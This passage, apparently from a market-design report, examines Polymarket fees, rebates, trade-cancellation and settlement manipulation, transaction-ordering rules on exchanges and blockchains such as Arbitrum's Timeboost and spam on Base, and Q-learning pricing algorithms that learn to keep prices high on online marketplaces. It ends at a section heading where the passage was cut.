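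Trading volumes don't isolate the effect of the February removal. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain data company Dune, reports that weekly volume in 15-minute markets fell from $260 million to $143 million that month. Armani attributes much of the fall to traders moving to Polymarket's newly opened five-minute markets, which grew to $258 million a week. Some makers may also have left because they had lost their protection.

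### Bots after the fees

Chepkova expected the fee to make the bots' strategy unprofitable at scale, but automated takers still did most of the trading more than a month later. Armani counted an account as a bot if it made at least 1,000 trades over ten or more days between 15 February and 15 March.

| Length of contract | Bots' share of takers' volume |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55% |
| 15 minutes | 62% |
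| 1 hour | 45% |
| 4 hours or longer | 31% |

In the five-minute markets, 6,189 bot accounts made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while the 43,898 casual accounts made about four each. The true share of bots may be higher, because another 40% of volume came from frequent traders who fell short of the bot threshold, and some of them probably used software too.

Armani's figures cover only one period, after the fees began, so they can't show whether bots became less dominant. The remaining bots may also have used different strategies from those that dominated in December. But the figures do show that the fees didn't return these markets to people trading by hand.

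Polymarket collected $23.7 million in fees between 7 January and 30 March and paid 20–25% of it to makers, according to Armani. He describes a cycle in which fees fund rebates, rebates narrow spreads, and narrower spreads attract more trading. His data support the first step, but he did not measure spreads.

### Wider spreads in a comparison across categories

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, estimated spreads. They collected 1.2 billion trade records from November 2022 to 28 April 2026, when Polymarket replaced its trading system. Because fees began at different times in different categories, they used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compared markets that had fees with markets that did not have them yet. Their main estimates exclude the short up-or-down contracts.

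| Measure | Estimated change | Standard error | Stable trend before the fees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective spread | +0.81 cents | 0.005 | Yes |
| Indicator of informed trading, from 0 to 1 | +0.016 | 0.001 | No |
| Wash trading, as a share of trading | −0.036 percentage points | 0.004 | Yes |

The indicator of informed trading measures how one-sided takers' orders are. If takers buy 80 shares and sell 20, the imbalance is 60 out of 100, or 0.6. One-sided trading can mean that some traders have information that others lack, though uninformed fans backing the same team would look similar. The indicator rose more in sports (by 0.042) and in the up-or-down markets (by 0.095).

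Qin and Yang suggest that the fee drove away casual traders, who gain little from each trade, while informed traders stayed because they expected larger profits. Makers then faced more adverse selection and widened their spreads. If this is right, the fee selected among takers by removing the harmless ones that makers depend on. In Toronto, where the exchange had introduced a rebate without changing its total fee, takers became less informed. Polymarket raised its total fee from zero, so it also made trading more expensive.

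Wash trading means trading with oneself or an accomplice to make a market look busy. At a rate of 0.04, each wash trade of 100 shares at 50 cents costs $1.00 in fees, or 75 cents if the same person collects a 25% rebate as the maker. The estimated fall in wash trading is tiny, about four trades in 10,000 if all trades are the same size. Qin and Yang identified wash trading by looking for trades that form closed loops between accounts, and they caution that nobody has checked this method against confirmed cases.

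The authors also warn against reading the estimates as precise effects. The indicator of informed trading was already changing before the fees, so some of its rise would probably have happened anyway. They call some of their statistical results implausibly strong and suspect that the standard errors are too small. The standard error for the spread, for example, would put the true effect within about a hundredth of a cent of the estimate. Their method can give biased results when a fee affects some categories more than others, and they left better-suited methods for later work.

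The size of the spread estimate is another reason for caution. The median effective spread in standard markets rose by 0.11 cents, from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 cents in early 2026. An average effect of 0.81 cents is hard to reconcile with that increase, although the two figures cover somewhat different markets and the fees applied for only part of the period.

The study's fee dates may be part of the problem. It lists January as the start of fees for crypto, but that month Polymarket charged fees only in 15-minute markets, which the main estimates exclude. They also exclude the five-minute markets, which had fees from their launch in February. Other crypto markets had no fees until March, when fees began only for new markets. The study lists most other categories under March, although their fees began on March 30. If Qin and Yang applied these dates to whole categories, they counted many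 markets as having fees while trading there was still free.

### Who the makers are

In Qin and Yang's data, the top 1% of maker addresses account for 84.1% of maker volume. This figure does not measure the rebate's effect, because it combines more than three years without rebates and less than four months with them, and it has no comparison group. Maker volume may have been just as concentrated before January.

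The top 1% of maker addresses includes more than 12,000 of the roughly 1.24 million in the data, so a handful of firms don't necessarily run every market. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach examined 600 markets and found that the median one was as concentrated as a market with 32 equally large makers. However, one firm can use several addresses, so there could be fewer independent makers.

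Makers in the fastest markets seem to earn little from the spread. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) studied 738,393 trades in five-minute Bitcoin contracts over about 24 hours. They found that 91.4% of regular makers' profit came from contracts they held until settlement. These makers gained $45,300 in total and retail traders lost $66,700.

According to the study, makers received no rebate, which contradicts Polymarket's changelog. A rebate could have added a lot to their profit. The contracts traded were worth $10.38 million in total, and the study gives a taker fee of 1.8%. If takers had paid that rate on every trade and Polymarket had returned a fifth of the fees to makers, all makers together would have received about $37,000. The true amount was probably lower, because the fee falls as prices move away from 50 cents.

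### Rewards for offers that never have to trade

Besides rebates, Polymarket pays liquidity rewards for posting offers, whether or not anyone accepts them. The amount depends on how large a maker's offers are, how close they are to the midpoint, and how consistently the maker posts them. Polymarket set aside more than $2 million in rewards for the 2026 US college basketball tournament. It paid at a rate of $60,000 a day for the main market during a game, and an offer had to stay in the order book for at least 3.5 seconds to qualify.

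Makers earn a rebate only when they trade, which risks a loss. They can earn a liquidity reward without trading, so it attracts anyone who can display offers while avoiding the losses those offers would normally cause. Offers must stay up for at least 3.5 seconds to qualify, which excludes those withdrawn immediately but can't ensure that a maker honours a trade.

Polymarket's two-stage system let traders avoid losses by cancelling trades after they were matched. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers, reports the trade to both sides, and then sends it to the blockchain to be completed. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found 2,037,304 trades or groups of trades that failed at the last step between August 2025 and August 2026, and attributes 994,196 of them (48.8%) to traders who deliberately cancelled after the match.

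According to the researchers, traders used these cancellations to escape bets that had started to lose, trap other bots that relied on the reported trades, and collect liquidity rewards with less risk. The researchers do not say how many of the 994,196 cases involved rewards, so the figure is not a count of reward farming.

Such cancellations could affect which makers survive. For example, two makers might each receive $20 a day in liquidity rewards, make $30 on winning trades and stand to lose $60 on losing ones.

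| Maker | Rewards | Winning trades | Losing trades | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes every trade | +$20 | +$30 | −$60 | −$10 |
| Cancels half of its losing trades | +$20 | +$30 | −$30 | +$20 |

The honest maker leaves and the canceller stays. The canceller's additional $30 comes from traders who believed they had won. A larger reward would keep the honest maker in business, but it would also pay the canceller more.

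Shen and colleagues estimate that completing the cancelled trades would have cost their owners $103.7 million, or 73 cents for every dollar at stake. The failures caused by these cancellations cost Polymarket only about $162,000 in blockchain fees, but they disrupted trading for everyone else. In the worst hour, on 4 May, 24.3% of attempts to complete trades failed.

Polymarket has introduced several countermeasures, and traders have responded with new variants, 37 in all. Blocking individual accounts works poorly because the traders use many disposable ones. The failures were better understood by the time the study appeared, but they continued because a gap remains between matching a trade and completing it.

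### Moving the price that settles a contract

The five-minute Bitcoin contract originally settled on a single price, the one at the end of the five minutes, so someone who held the contract could also profit by briefly moving the price of Bitcoin itself. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

After Polymarket launched the contract, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the result was still close. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by real news should last. For 15-minute contracts, the imbalance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

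Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these periods, when the late trading went against a side with a 90–100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

The taker fee offered little protection against people who could overturn a near-certain result, because it falls to almost nothing when a result is nearly certain. At a rate of 0.04, 100 shares of a contract priced at 5 cents cost $5.00 plus a fee of $0.19. If the unlikely result happens, the buyer gains almost $95.

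Dai and colleagues argue that hedging by market makers does not explain most of the late buying and selling of Bitcoin. Makers sometimes trade Bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts they have sold. They have very little risk to offset when a contract's result is almost certain, yet late trading overturned the expected results of such contracts too. Makers would also tend to adjust their positions throughout the five minutes, while this trading came in a burst at the end.

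On 7 August Polymarket began settling the contract on a time-weighted average of prices from the last 30 seconds. A week later it extended the window to 60 seconds. Its announcement came about two weeks after press coverage of the study's first version.

Using an average price makes it less effective to push Bitcoin's price up briefly, for example by $10 for the last ten seconds when it is $6 below the level at which the "Up" contract pays.

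| Settlement rule | Effect of the push | Bitcoin's position for settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Single final price | +$10.00 | $4.00 above |
| 30-second average | +$3.33 | $2.67 below |
| 60-second average | +$1.67 | $4.33 below |

Under the final rule, the same person would have to raise the price by more than $36 for ten seconds, or by more than $6 for the whole minute. Both cost more, and the longer attempt gives other traders time to push the price back.

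The change appears to have worked. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and the bursts that remained no longer helped an unlikely result win. Dai and colleagues also found no sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

The researchers identified 921 accounts as manipulators from their gains in the 79 days before the change. Together, these accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated periods before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

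This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers chose accounts with high past profits, so the accounts' results would probably have fallen under any rule because of regression to the mean, which also affected the rankings of Nasdaq's makers. A manipulator could also have returned with a new account. The evidence from Binance is stronger because it doesn't depend on which accounts the researchers chose or which account names traders use.

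Polymarket made other changes at about the same time, including faster matching in July and a shorter taker delay on 17 August. Neither would reduce the effect of a Bitcoin trade on the settlement price, so they are unlikely to explain why late trading stopped deciding results. Of the rule changes in 2026, the average settlement price is the one with the clearest evidence of removing a harmful strategy. It made the strategy unprofitable, so Polymarket didn't need to identify anyone using it.

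Retail traders probably gained most, since in an earlier sample covering about two months they lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, while market makers lost $0.6 million. These figures also depend on how the researchers sorted accounts.

### What account records reveal about switching

Bots that used to buy outdated offers could have responded to the fees by becoming makers, since makers pay no fee. They already had fast connections and programs that estimated a contract's value. Polymarket's records identify the maker and taker in each completed trade, so researchers could check whether this happened.

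The records are accurate enough for the task. In *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) compared Polymarket's public reports with the blockchain on 12 days. They agreed on the taker's side in all 24.5 million trades he could match.

A researcher could calculate each account's maker share (the fraction of its volume traded as a maker) before and after 5 January. The table shows three processes that would each reduce the number of bots trading mainly as takers.

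| Account | Maker share in December | Maker share in February | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | The bot switched roles |
| B | 5% | No trades | It stopped, moved elsewhere or opened a new account |
| C | No account | 90% | It is a new maker, or B under another address |

Account A would be evidence of adaptation, and many such accounts would show that the change was common. Comparing them with bots in markets that still had no fees would help show whether the fee caused it. None of the studies described here followed accounts in this way. Armani classified only takers, and only after the fees started, while Qin and Yang give a single concentration figure for the whole period.

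Accounts B and C are harder to interpret because the blockchain does not record who owns an address. A bot that moved to Kalshi, a rival prediction market, would disappear from Polymarket's data. The blockchain also omits offers that nobody accepted, so a bot that began posting thousands of offers but rarely traded would barely appear as a maker.

Comparisons over a longer period are also difficult because Polymarket replaced its trading system on 28 April, deleting every waiting offer, and began moving users to a new kind of account on 4 May. Some traders may therefore have new addresses but the same strategies. As Dubach notes, the April change affected all markets at once, so there are no unchanged markets for comparison. The records from December to April offer the best chance of seeing bots switch from taking to making, because only some markets had fees then.

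## Who goes first: ordering rules on stock exchanges and blockchains

Polymarket's taker delay protected some makers by changing whose request took effect first. When several agents want the same trade, a platform needs a rule for ordering their requests. Depending on the rule, agents compete by being faster, paying more or trying more often.

### A microsecond's lead

Most stock exchanges trade continuously, handling requests one at a time as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, call this a flaw in market design, because a firm can always gain by becoming slightly faster than its rivals. Slides on their proposal, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, add that the opportunities for profit remain even as firms get faster.

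Suppose a maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.02, and news raises their value to $10.06. Bot A's order reaches the exchange 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) later, and bot B's arrives after 51. A buys all the shares and gains $40, and B gets nothing. If B pays for a connection that is two microseconds faster, B wins the next trade like this, and A has a reason to upgrade too.

Budish and colleagues would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price that balances supply and demand. A's lead would matter only if a batch happened to end in the one microsecond between the two orders:

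1 microsecond / 100,000 microseconds = 1 in 100,000

The lead is then worth 0.04 cents per race instead of $40. Within a batch, the bots compete on price. If prices move in one-cent steps, both will bid $10.05, since buying at $10.06 earns nothing. They share a gain of $10, and the maker loses $10 instead of $40. The maker may also escape the loss. If its program needs two milliseconds to cancel, it will be too late only when the news comes in the last two milliseconds of a batch, about 2% of the time.

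Even with batching, the exchange needs a rule for dividing the shares when both bots bid $10.05. Favoring the earlier order would restart the race, and dividing the shares by order size would encourage bots to order more than they want. The only exchange to adopt batching may also lose traders who want to trade immediately, much as Nasdaq lost makers when it cut its rebate on its own.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites Kyle and Lee, who propose a fully continuous market instead of batch auctions, with traders buying or selling at a steady rate over time. Either redesign would require an overhaul of market infrastructure, while a speed bump is easy to add. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that batch auctions would also make brief crashes less likely by deepening order books.

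### A speed bump that rewarded speed

On 21 September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding almost every incoming order for a random one to three milliseconds. Traders could post and cancel offers without the delay if they paid a higher fee and met a minimum order size, which was at least 500 shares. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) studied 232 stocks before and after the change.

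The exemption helped makers avoid trading with large investors. Suppose a fund wants 4,000 shares and finds 1,000 for sale at $10.02 on each of four exchanges. Its broker sends four orders at once. Three trade immediately, but Alpha delays the fourth. A fast maker on Alpha sees the trades elsewhere and cancels its offer, so the fund pays $10.03 or more for its last 1,000 shares.

This happened often. Traders whose large orders used up the best price across the market got 85% of the shares displayed on Alpha before the change and 34% after it. In stocks with a 500-share minimum, orders for exactly 500 shares rose from 0.6% of cancelled volume on Alpha to 62%, which suggests that makers were using the exemption.

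| Change, in cents per share | Alpha | Other main exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | −0.69 | +0.21 to +0.31 |
| Makers' revenue after adverse selection and fees | +1.23 | −0.12 to −0.37 |

Makers on Alpha took more of the harmless trades from small investors, which left makers on other exchanges with more of the dangerous ones. Across all the exchanges, the quoted spread widened by 0.24 cents and takers' effective spread by 0.17 cents. The number of shares displayed at the best price rose by about 17%, but more trades continued at worse prices because some of those shares disappeared when a large order arrived.

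Alpha also began charging makers and paying takers on the same day, which could have attracted small investors' orders even without the speed bump. To separate the two changes, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with nearly the same fees and no speed bump. Makers earned about the same on both exchanges when Alpha's book contained no exempt offers, but earned an extra 0.52 cents a share on Alpha when it did. The test is imperfect because makers chose when to post exempt offers, but it makes the fees an unlikely explanation.

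The speed bump also favored fast makers over slow ones. It slowed most orders but raised the reward for reacting within a millisecond. Fast makers earned 0.49 cents a share more than slow ones on CX-2 and 1.61 cents more on Alpha. Slow makers did worse on Alpha than on CX-2.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* calls the evidence of harm mixed and cites Anderson and colleagues, who found that Alpha's speed bump had no direct effect on spreads. By November 2023, Alpha had replaced the random delay with a fixed one of one millisecond (TSX, 2023). A broker can allow for a fixed delay by sending its order to Alpha one millisecond before it sends orders to other exchanges.

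A random delay that applied to everyone would create a different problem. Budish and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, warn that traders would send many copies of the same order, hoping that one would get a short delay. Bots on some blockchains compete in a similar way.

### Bidding for position on Ethereum

A blockchain adds transactions in groups called blocks, and whoever assembles a block chooses the order of its transactions. Much of the trading takes place in pools, programs that hold two tokens and set a price from the amounts they hold. If one pool sells a token for $100 and another buys it for $103, the first bot to trade with both earns $3 before fees, and its trades close the gap before the next bot arrives.

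*Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, described how bots on Ethereum competed for such profits in bidding wars it called priority gas auctions. Gas measures the computing work in a transaction, and users offered a fee for each unit. Bots could see one another's waiting transactions, so if one offered $5 to be first to a $100 profit, another could offer $6. The bidding could continue until most of the $100 went to the miner, the operator who assembled the block. The losing bot's transaction usually entered the block too, where it took up space and failed, but the bot still paid a fee.

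Much of this bidding later moved into private auctions. Specialised firms called builders now assemble most Ethereum blocks. Bots send bids to builders, who in turn bid for the right to supply the next block. Much of the money goes to validators, the operators who replaced miners. The highest bidder still goes first, but failed attempts no longer fill the blocks because builders leave out most losing transactions, as Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blockspace Under Pressure*.

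### Arbitrum sells a head start

Arbitrum is a rollup, a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. A single operator, the sequencer, orders the transactions. It used to process them first come, first served, which favored traders with fast connections. On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions the right to use an express lane for each minute. The sequencer delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds.

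Suppose the price of ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, jumps on a large exchange while a pool on Arbitrum still sells it at the old price. Bot S can reach the sequencer in 10 milliseconds and bot M in 150. Under the old rule, which processed transactions in order of arrival, S wins. If M holds the express lane, the sequencer processes M's transaction at 150 milliseconds but delays S's by 200, to 210, so M wins. Bidders submit sealed bids for the lane, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If M bids 0.010 ETH and S bids 0.007, M pays 0.007. If nobody else bids, M pays the minimum, originally 0.001 ETH.

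Arbitrum hoped its express lane auctions would reduce races and spam (failed attempts sent in bulk) and raise money for the Arbitrum DAO, which governs the network. In *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) examined 494,608 auctions up to April 2026 and found that three firms won 99.74% of them. The trading firm Selini Capital won 45.7%, its rival Wintermute about 32%, and Kairos, which resells access to the lane, about 22%.

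The auction favors firms that can trade on Arbitrum and a large outside exchange at almost the same time. Selini paid about 1,009 ETH for the lane. Its customers and programs earned an estimated 2,532 ETH there from price gaps with outside exchanges, but only 116 ETH from gaps between pools. A firm that traded only between pools could not have afforded to win so often. A few fast firms may have won most of the earlier races too, so these figures don't show that the auction created the concentration.

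Of the 48.5 million transactions in the express lane, 30.49% failed. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost does not reduce spam, but in their data, failures across the whole network fell from 13.83% of transactions before the launch to 12.61% afterwards. Other changes on Arbitrum over the same period could explain this small drop.

*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025), by Capponi and Zhu, looks instead for bursts of nearly identical transactions, a sign that a bot is racing. It found that spam fell after the launch, according to Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026) in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*. The two results can both be right, because the auction may have discouraged races in the ordinary lane while giving the winner little reason to be selective. Once a firm has paid for the minute, another attempt costs only the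 network fee. Wintermute's fees averaged about two cents per express transaction in August 2025, judging by data in Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues' *TimeBoost* (2025).

### When the bidders stopped competing

In August 2025, Wintermute and Selini earned an estimated $1.07 million from express-lane trades and paid $579,000 for the lane, or 54% of those earnings. The estimate assumes they could resell what they bought at the market price five seconds later. Counting only profitable trades raises their earnings to $2.14 million and lowers the share to 27%. On either measure, both firms made a profit after paying for the lane.

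On 12 February 2026, the two trading firms stopped bidding competitively and began to buy access through Kairos. Arbitrum raised the minimum bid six days later and reversed the increase a week after that. The last column below compares auction payments with the two trading firms' estimated profits, counting profitable trades in both lanes.

| Period in 2026 | Minimum bid | Winners, as a share of rounds with bids | Payments / profits |
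|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 ETH | Selini 53%, Wintermute 45% | 7.4% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 ETH | Kairos 99.6% | 5.8% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 ETH | Wintermute 73%, in only 194 rounds | 0.4% |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 ETH | Kairos 78% | 6.0% |

In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so revenue is low when the runner-up bids little. In early February the price averaged 62.7% of the top bid, but in the last period it was 14.8%. On a top bid of 0.010 ETH, Arbitrum's revenue would fall from about 0.0063 to 0.0015 ETH. Wintermute and Selini had less reason to bid against Kairos once it became their supplier.

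One unidentified bidder showed how much the runner-up's bid affects the price. Kairos had been bidding a fixed 0.004 ETH and paying little more than the minimum. For several hours on 17 and 18 February, the newcomer bid 0.00397 ETH in every round. Over its whole active period, it won 13 rounds but set the price in 1,238.

Öz and colleagues found that the trading firms' total profits changed little after the switch, which suggests that the resale market mostly redistributed money instead of creating new gains. They call the new pattern coordination but don't claim that the firms had an agreement. The two firms seem to have paid Kairos privately, so outsiders don't know how the three divided what Arbitrum lost.

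Resale also seems to have made failures more common. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that 40.8% of transactions sent through Kairos failed, compared with 32.1% for Wintermute. In one block, Kairos submitted six transactions and collected payment only from the two that succeeded. When the researchers replayed each of the six separately, all succeeded, so the transactions had apparently interfered with one another. Customers who pay Kairos only when a transaction succeeds have little reason to limit their attempts.

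Öz and colleagues suggest a minimum bid that rises with recent price swings:

minimum bid = c × σ²

where σ is the volatility of the price of ether shortly before the auction closes and c is a constant. If volatility doubles, the minimum quadruples. Applied to data from August 2025 to January 2026, the rule would have raised at least 80% of the sum of the top bids. But firms might have bid less often if they had faced it. When Arbitrum raised the minimum to 0.0075 ETH in February, almost all rounds went without a bid.

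### Many attempts at almost no cost

On blockchains with very low fees, a bot can compete by trying constantly. A bot that succeeds once in 200 attempts and earns $1 each time makes money as long as an attempt costs less than half a cent. If anyone can enter, bots keep adding attempts until the fees use up the profit. In simplified form,

number of attempts = total profit available / fee per attempt

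With $100 available, bots can make 10,000 attempts at a one-cent fee or 1,000 at a ten-cent fee. They spend $100 on fees either way, but the higher fee leaves much more room for other users.

An Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made rollups much cheaper to use. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that the share of transactions that failed on five rollups then rose from 5% to 10–20%. Bots rarely offered higher fees to go first, even where they could, and sent duplicate transactions instead. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found almost no such activity on Ethereum itself.

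The effect was especially large on Base, a rollup that expanded its capacity after the upgrade. According to Wang and colleagues, spam on Base used 184 times as much gas in June 2025 as in March 2024, while other transactions used 11 times as much. When Base cut its capacity target that month, spam fell by 34%, but other activity also fell, by 24%.

In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) used nine months of Base data to distinguish two kinds of bot. Targeted bots use their own computers to find a price gap, then send a transaction to exploit it. Probing bots send transactions that search many pools and trade only if they find a gap. The table leaves out an intermediate type that checks a single route before trading.

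| June 2025–February 2026 | Targeted bots | Probing bots |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trades | 7.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Failed attempts | 23.6 million | 934.3 million |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 24.5% | 0.5% |
| Average cost per success | 0.000095 ETH | 0.000253 ETH |

In July 2025, Base introduced Flashblocks, which divide each two-second block into steps of 200 milliseconds. The early steps have little room, which disadvantages transactions that search many pools. Probing bots fell from 63% of active bots in the four weeks before the change to 25% in the four weeks after it. The 741 that disappeared had searched the most pools per attempt. The 37 that remained had already searched fewer, and their median number of readings before each successful trade fell from 39 to 12.

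Spam from probing bots nevertheless rose by 3%, because the active ones sent over four times as many failed attempts per week. Flashblocks had made large searches less competitive without making attempts expensive. Some of the 741 exits may have been adaptation, because Wu and Öz identify bots by address and an owner can run a changed bot under a new address, as on Polymarket. The number of probing bots had also been falling for weeks before Flashblocks.

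Between December 2025 and February 2026, Base introduced a minimum fee and raised it 25-fold. A typical failed probe used about 72,000 units of gas, so if ether cost $2,500, the minimum cost of a probe would have risen from 0.004 to 0.09 cents. Even this small charge matters to a bot that fails hundreds of times for each success. Bots with many failures and small gains were the most likely to leave, while some that searched widely for large gains stayed.

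Probing bots fell from 22% to 8% of active bots over the period, mostly because the number of other bots grew. The number of probing bots fell only from 42 to 35. The 28% drop in gas used by spam between October and February is better evidence that the fee worked, although Wang and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed.

### Who wins and who gets the money

| Ordering rule | What wins | Who gains |
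|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | Speed | The fastest firm and its technology suppliers |
| Frequent batch auctions (proposed) | The best price | Makers with outdated offers, who lose less |
| Alpha's delay with an exemption | Speed in cancelling | Fast makers on Alpha, and the exchange through its fee |
| Public or private bidding on Ethereum | The highest payment | The bot that wins, and those who assemble or approve blocks |
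| Timeboost | The highest advance bid | The lane's users, Kairos and the Arbitrum DAO |
| Very low fees on Base | Many cheap attempts | Successful bots, and Base through fees on failures |

Auctions can take money away from a race for speed, but that money doesn't always go to the traders whose prices are outdated. In the batch-auction example, competition between the two bots returned $30 of the $40 to the maker with the outdated offer. When bots bid for Arbitrum's express lane, the money goes to the Arbitrum DAO, while the people who supplied the pool's currencies still sell at the old price. The arbitrage keeps the pool's price accurate, but the profit comes largely from these suppliers. The auction also favors the firms that can extract the most from them in one minute, because those firms can afford the highest bids.

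## Which seller a shop shows: pricing algorithms and AI buyers

An online shop decides which seller a buyer sees first, much as a stock exchange decides whose order goes first. When several merchants offer the same product, most buyers never look past the one the shop features. The shop also charges fees, as an exchange does, but a seller that nobody sees earns nothing, whatever the fee. Pricing programs adapt to how the shop chooses which seller to feature. When the buyer is also a program, its tendencies determine which sellers succeed, even though nobody wrote them as rules.

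### Amazon's featured offer

An Amazon product page has a "Buy Box", which names one seller and contains the button to buy. Other sellers' offers are on a separate page. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) tracked sellers of 1,641 best-selling products in 2014 and 2015. At that time, 82% of Amazon's sales went through the Buy Box, and Amazon took a 15% commission in most product categories.

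Amazon does not publish its formula for choosing the featured seller, so researchers trained a model to predict it. Two measures of how a seller's price compared with the lowest price accounted for 69% of the model's weighting. Customer ratings and feedback accounted for 19%, and being Amazon accounted for 10%. The model predicted the featured seller correctly at least 75% of the time, while always guessing the cheapest seller was right 50–60% of the time.

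To find sellers that used pricing software, the researchers looked for prices that closely followed a target, such as the lowest rival price, and changed at least 20 times. They found 543 such sellers, or 2.4% of the total. These sellers won the Buy Box more often than others, even when they did not have the lowest price. They also typically offered a product for 30 days, compared with 15 for other sellers.

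These figures suggest that the Buy Box favored algorithmic sellers, but they don't show that the software was the reason. The algorithmic sellers also had far more customer feedback, which appeared to improve a seller's chances under Amazon's formula. Winning the Buy Box brings sales and therefore more feedback, so an early lead could persist. The difference in survival is also partly a result of the test, because a seller that leaves quickly has little time to change its price 20 times.

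Pricing software doesn't always lower prices. One seller in the study matched the lower of two rivals' prices. It was willing to sell for $12, but most of the time it charged up to 40% more because its rivals did. If the rivals also use pricing software, nothing guarantees that any of them will cut its price first.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, simulated this situation with Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from its own results. Each seller's program repeats four steps:

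1. It looks up the prices that all sellers charged in the last round.
2. It consults a table that estimates, for that situation, the total future profit from each price it could charge. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.
3. It observes its profit and its rivals' new prices.
4. It corrects the one entry in the table that it has just tested.

The correction is

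new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

where α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much it values the next round's profit compared with this round's. The main simulations used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15.

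With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each program faces 225 situations and has 3,375 estimates to learn. Random experiments become rarer over time, and the simulation ends once neither program has changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

Pricing programs can learn that undercutting lowers their total profit, even though they aren't programmed to cooperate. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a round at a high price and $6 at a low one, and a seller that undercuts the other earns $15 for one round before its rival also cuts its price for good. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, keeping the high price is worth 10 / 0.05 = $200, while undercutting is worth 15 + 0.95 × 6 / 0.05 = $129. At δ = 0.2, keeping the high price is worth $12.50 and undercutting is worth $16.50, so the high price doesn't last. Faster repricing has the same effect as a higher δ, because a rival can respond before the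 undercutting has earned much.

Johnson and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello in which programs learned this kind of reward and punishment. In their own simulation, where each item costs the seller $1, the programs also settled on prices well above the competitive level.

| Products | Competitive price | Price the programs reached | Price under full collusion |
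|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | $1.47 | $1.68 | $1.93 |
| Similar | $1.10 | $1.74 | $1.89 |

For similar products, the programs got 80% of the way from competition to full collusion. Sellers on real platforms may use simpler software. A doctoral thesis by Bramante found that commercial repricing tools are often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones can behave collusively in some markets. An article in The Sling argues that such tools keep Amazon's prices up, and that a setting such as "match but do not undercut" could do this without any learning.

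### Two display rules

The simpler of the two rules that Johnson and colleagues tested shows buyers only the cheapest sellers. If sellers compete, this pushes prices down to cost, because a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals is no longer shown. Buyers lose some variety, but Johnson and colleagues proved that they still gain overall if the platform shows more than about 37% of the products. With ten competing sellers, the platform has to show at least four, or buyers end up worse off.

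The rule can fail when sellers collude by all charging the same high price and letting the platform choose at random which of them to show. If the platform shows one seller at a time, full collusion can last whenever δ is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of sellers. That threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten, and the simulated sellers had a δ of 0.95. The collusive price falls a little, because a group that can sell only one product at a time doesn't risk taking sales from its other products. But the fall is too small to make up for the lost variety.

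The second rule also looks at past prices. The platform shows the cheapest seller and keeps showing it as long as that seller does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. A seller that cuts its price therefore wins future sales as well as today's, and its rivals can't easily punish it.

The demand in the simulation shows why this breaks up collusion. Suppose two sellers of distinct products take turns in the display slot at the collusive price for a single displayed product, about $1.80, and a rival must undercut the displayed seller by more than 30 cents to replace it. Out of every 100 shoppers, 69 buy, and the sellers earn a total profit of about $55, or $27.60 each on average. If one seller cuts its price and takes the slot, it can later charge $1.30 and keep the slot, because a rival would have to sell below the $1 cost to displace it. At $1.30, 94 shoppers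 buy and the seller earns $28.30, slightly more than its share of the collusive profit. Both sellers have this option, so the agreement can't hold. In theory, competition for the slot then pushes the price down to cost.

### What the simulated sellers did

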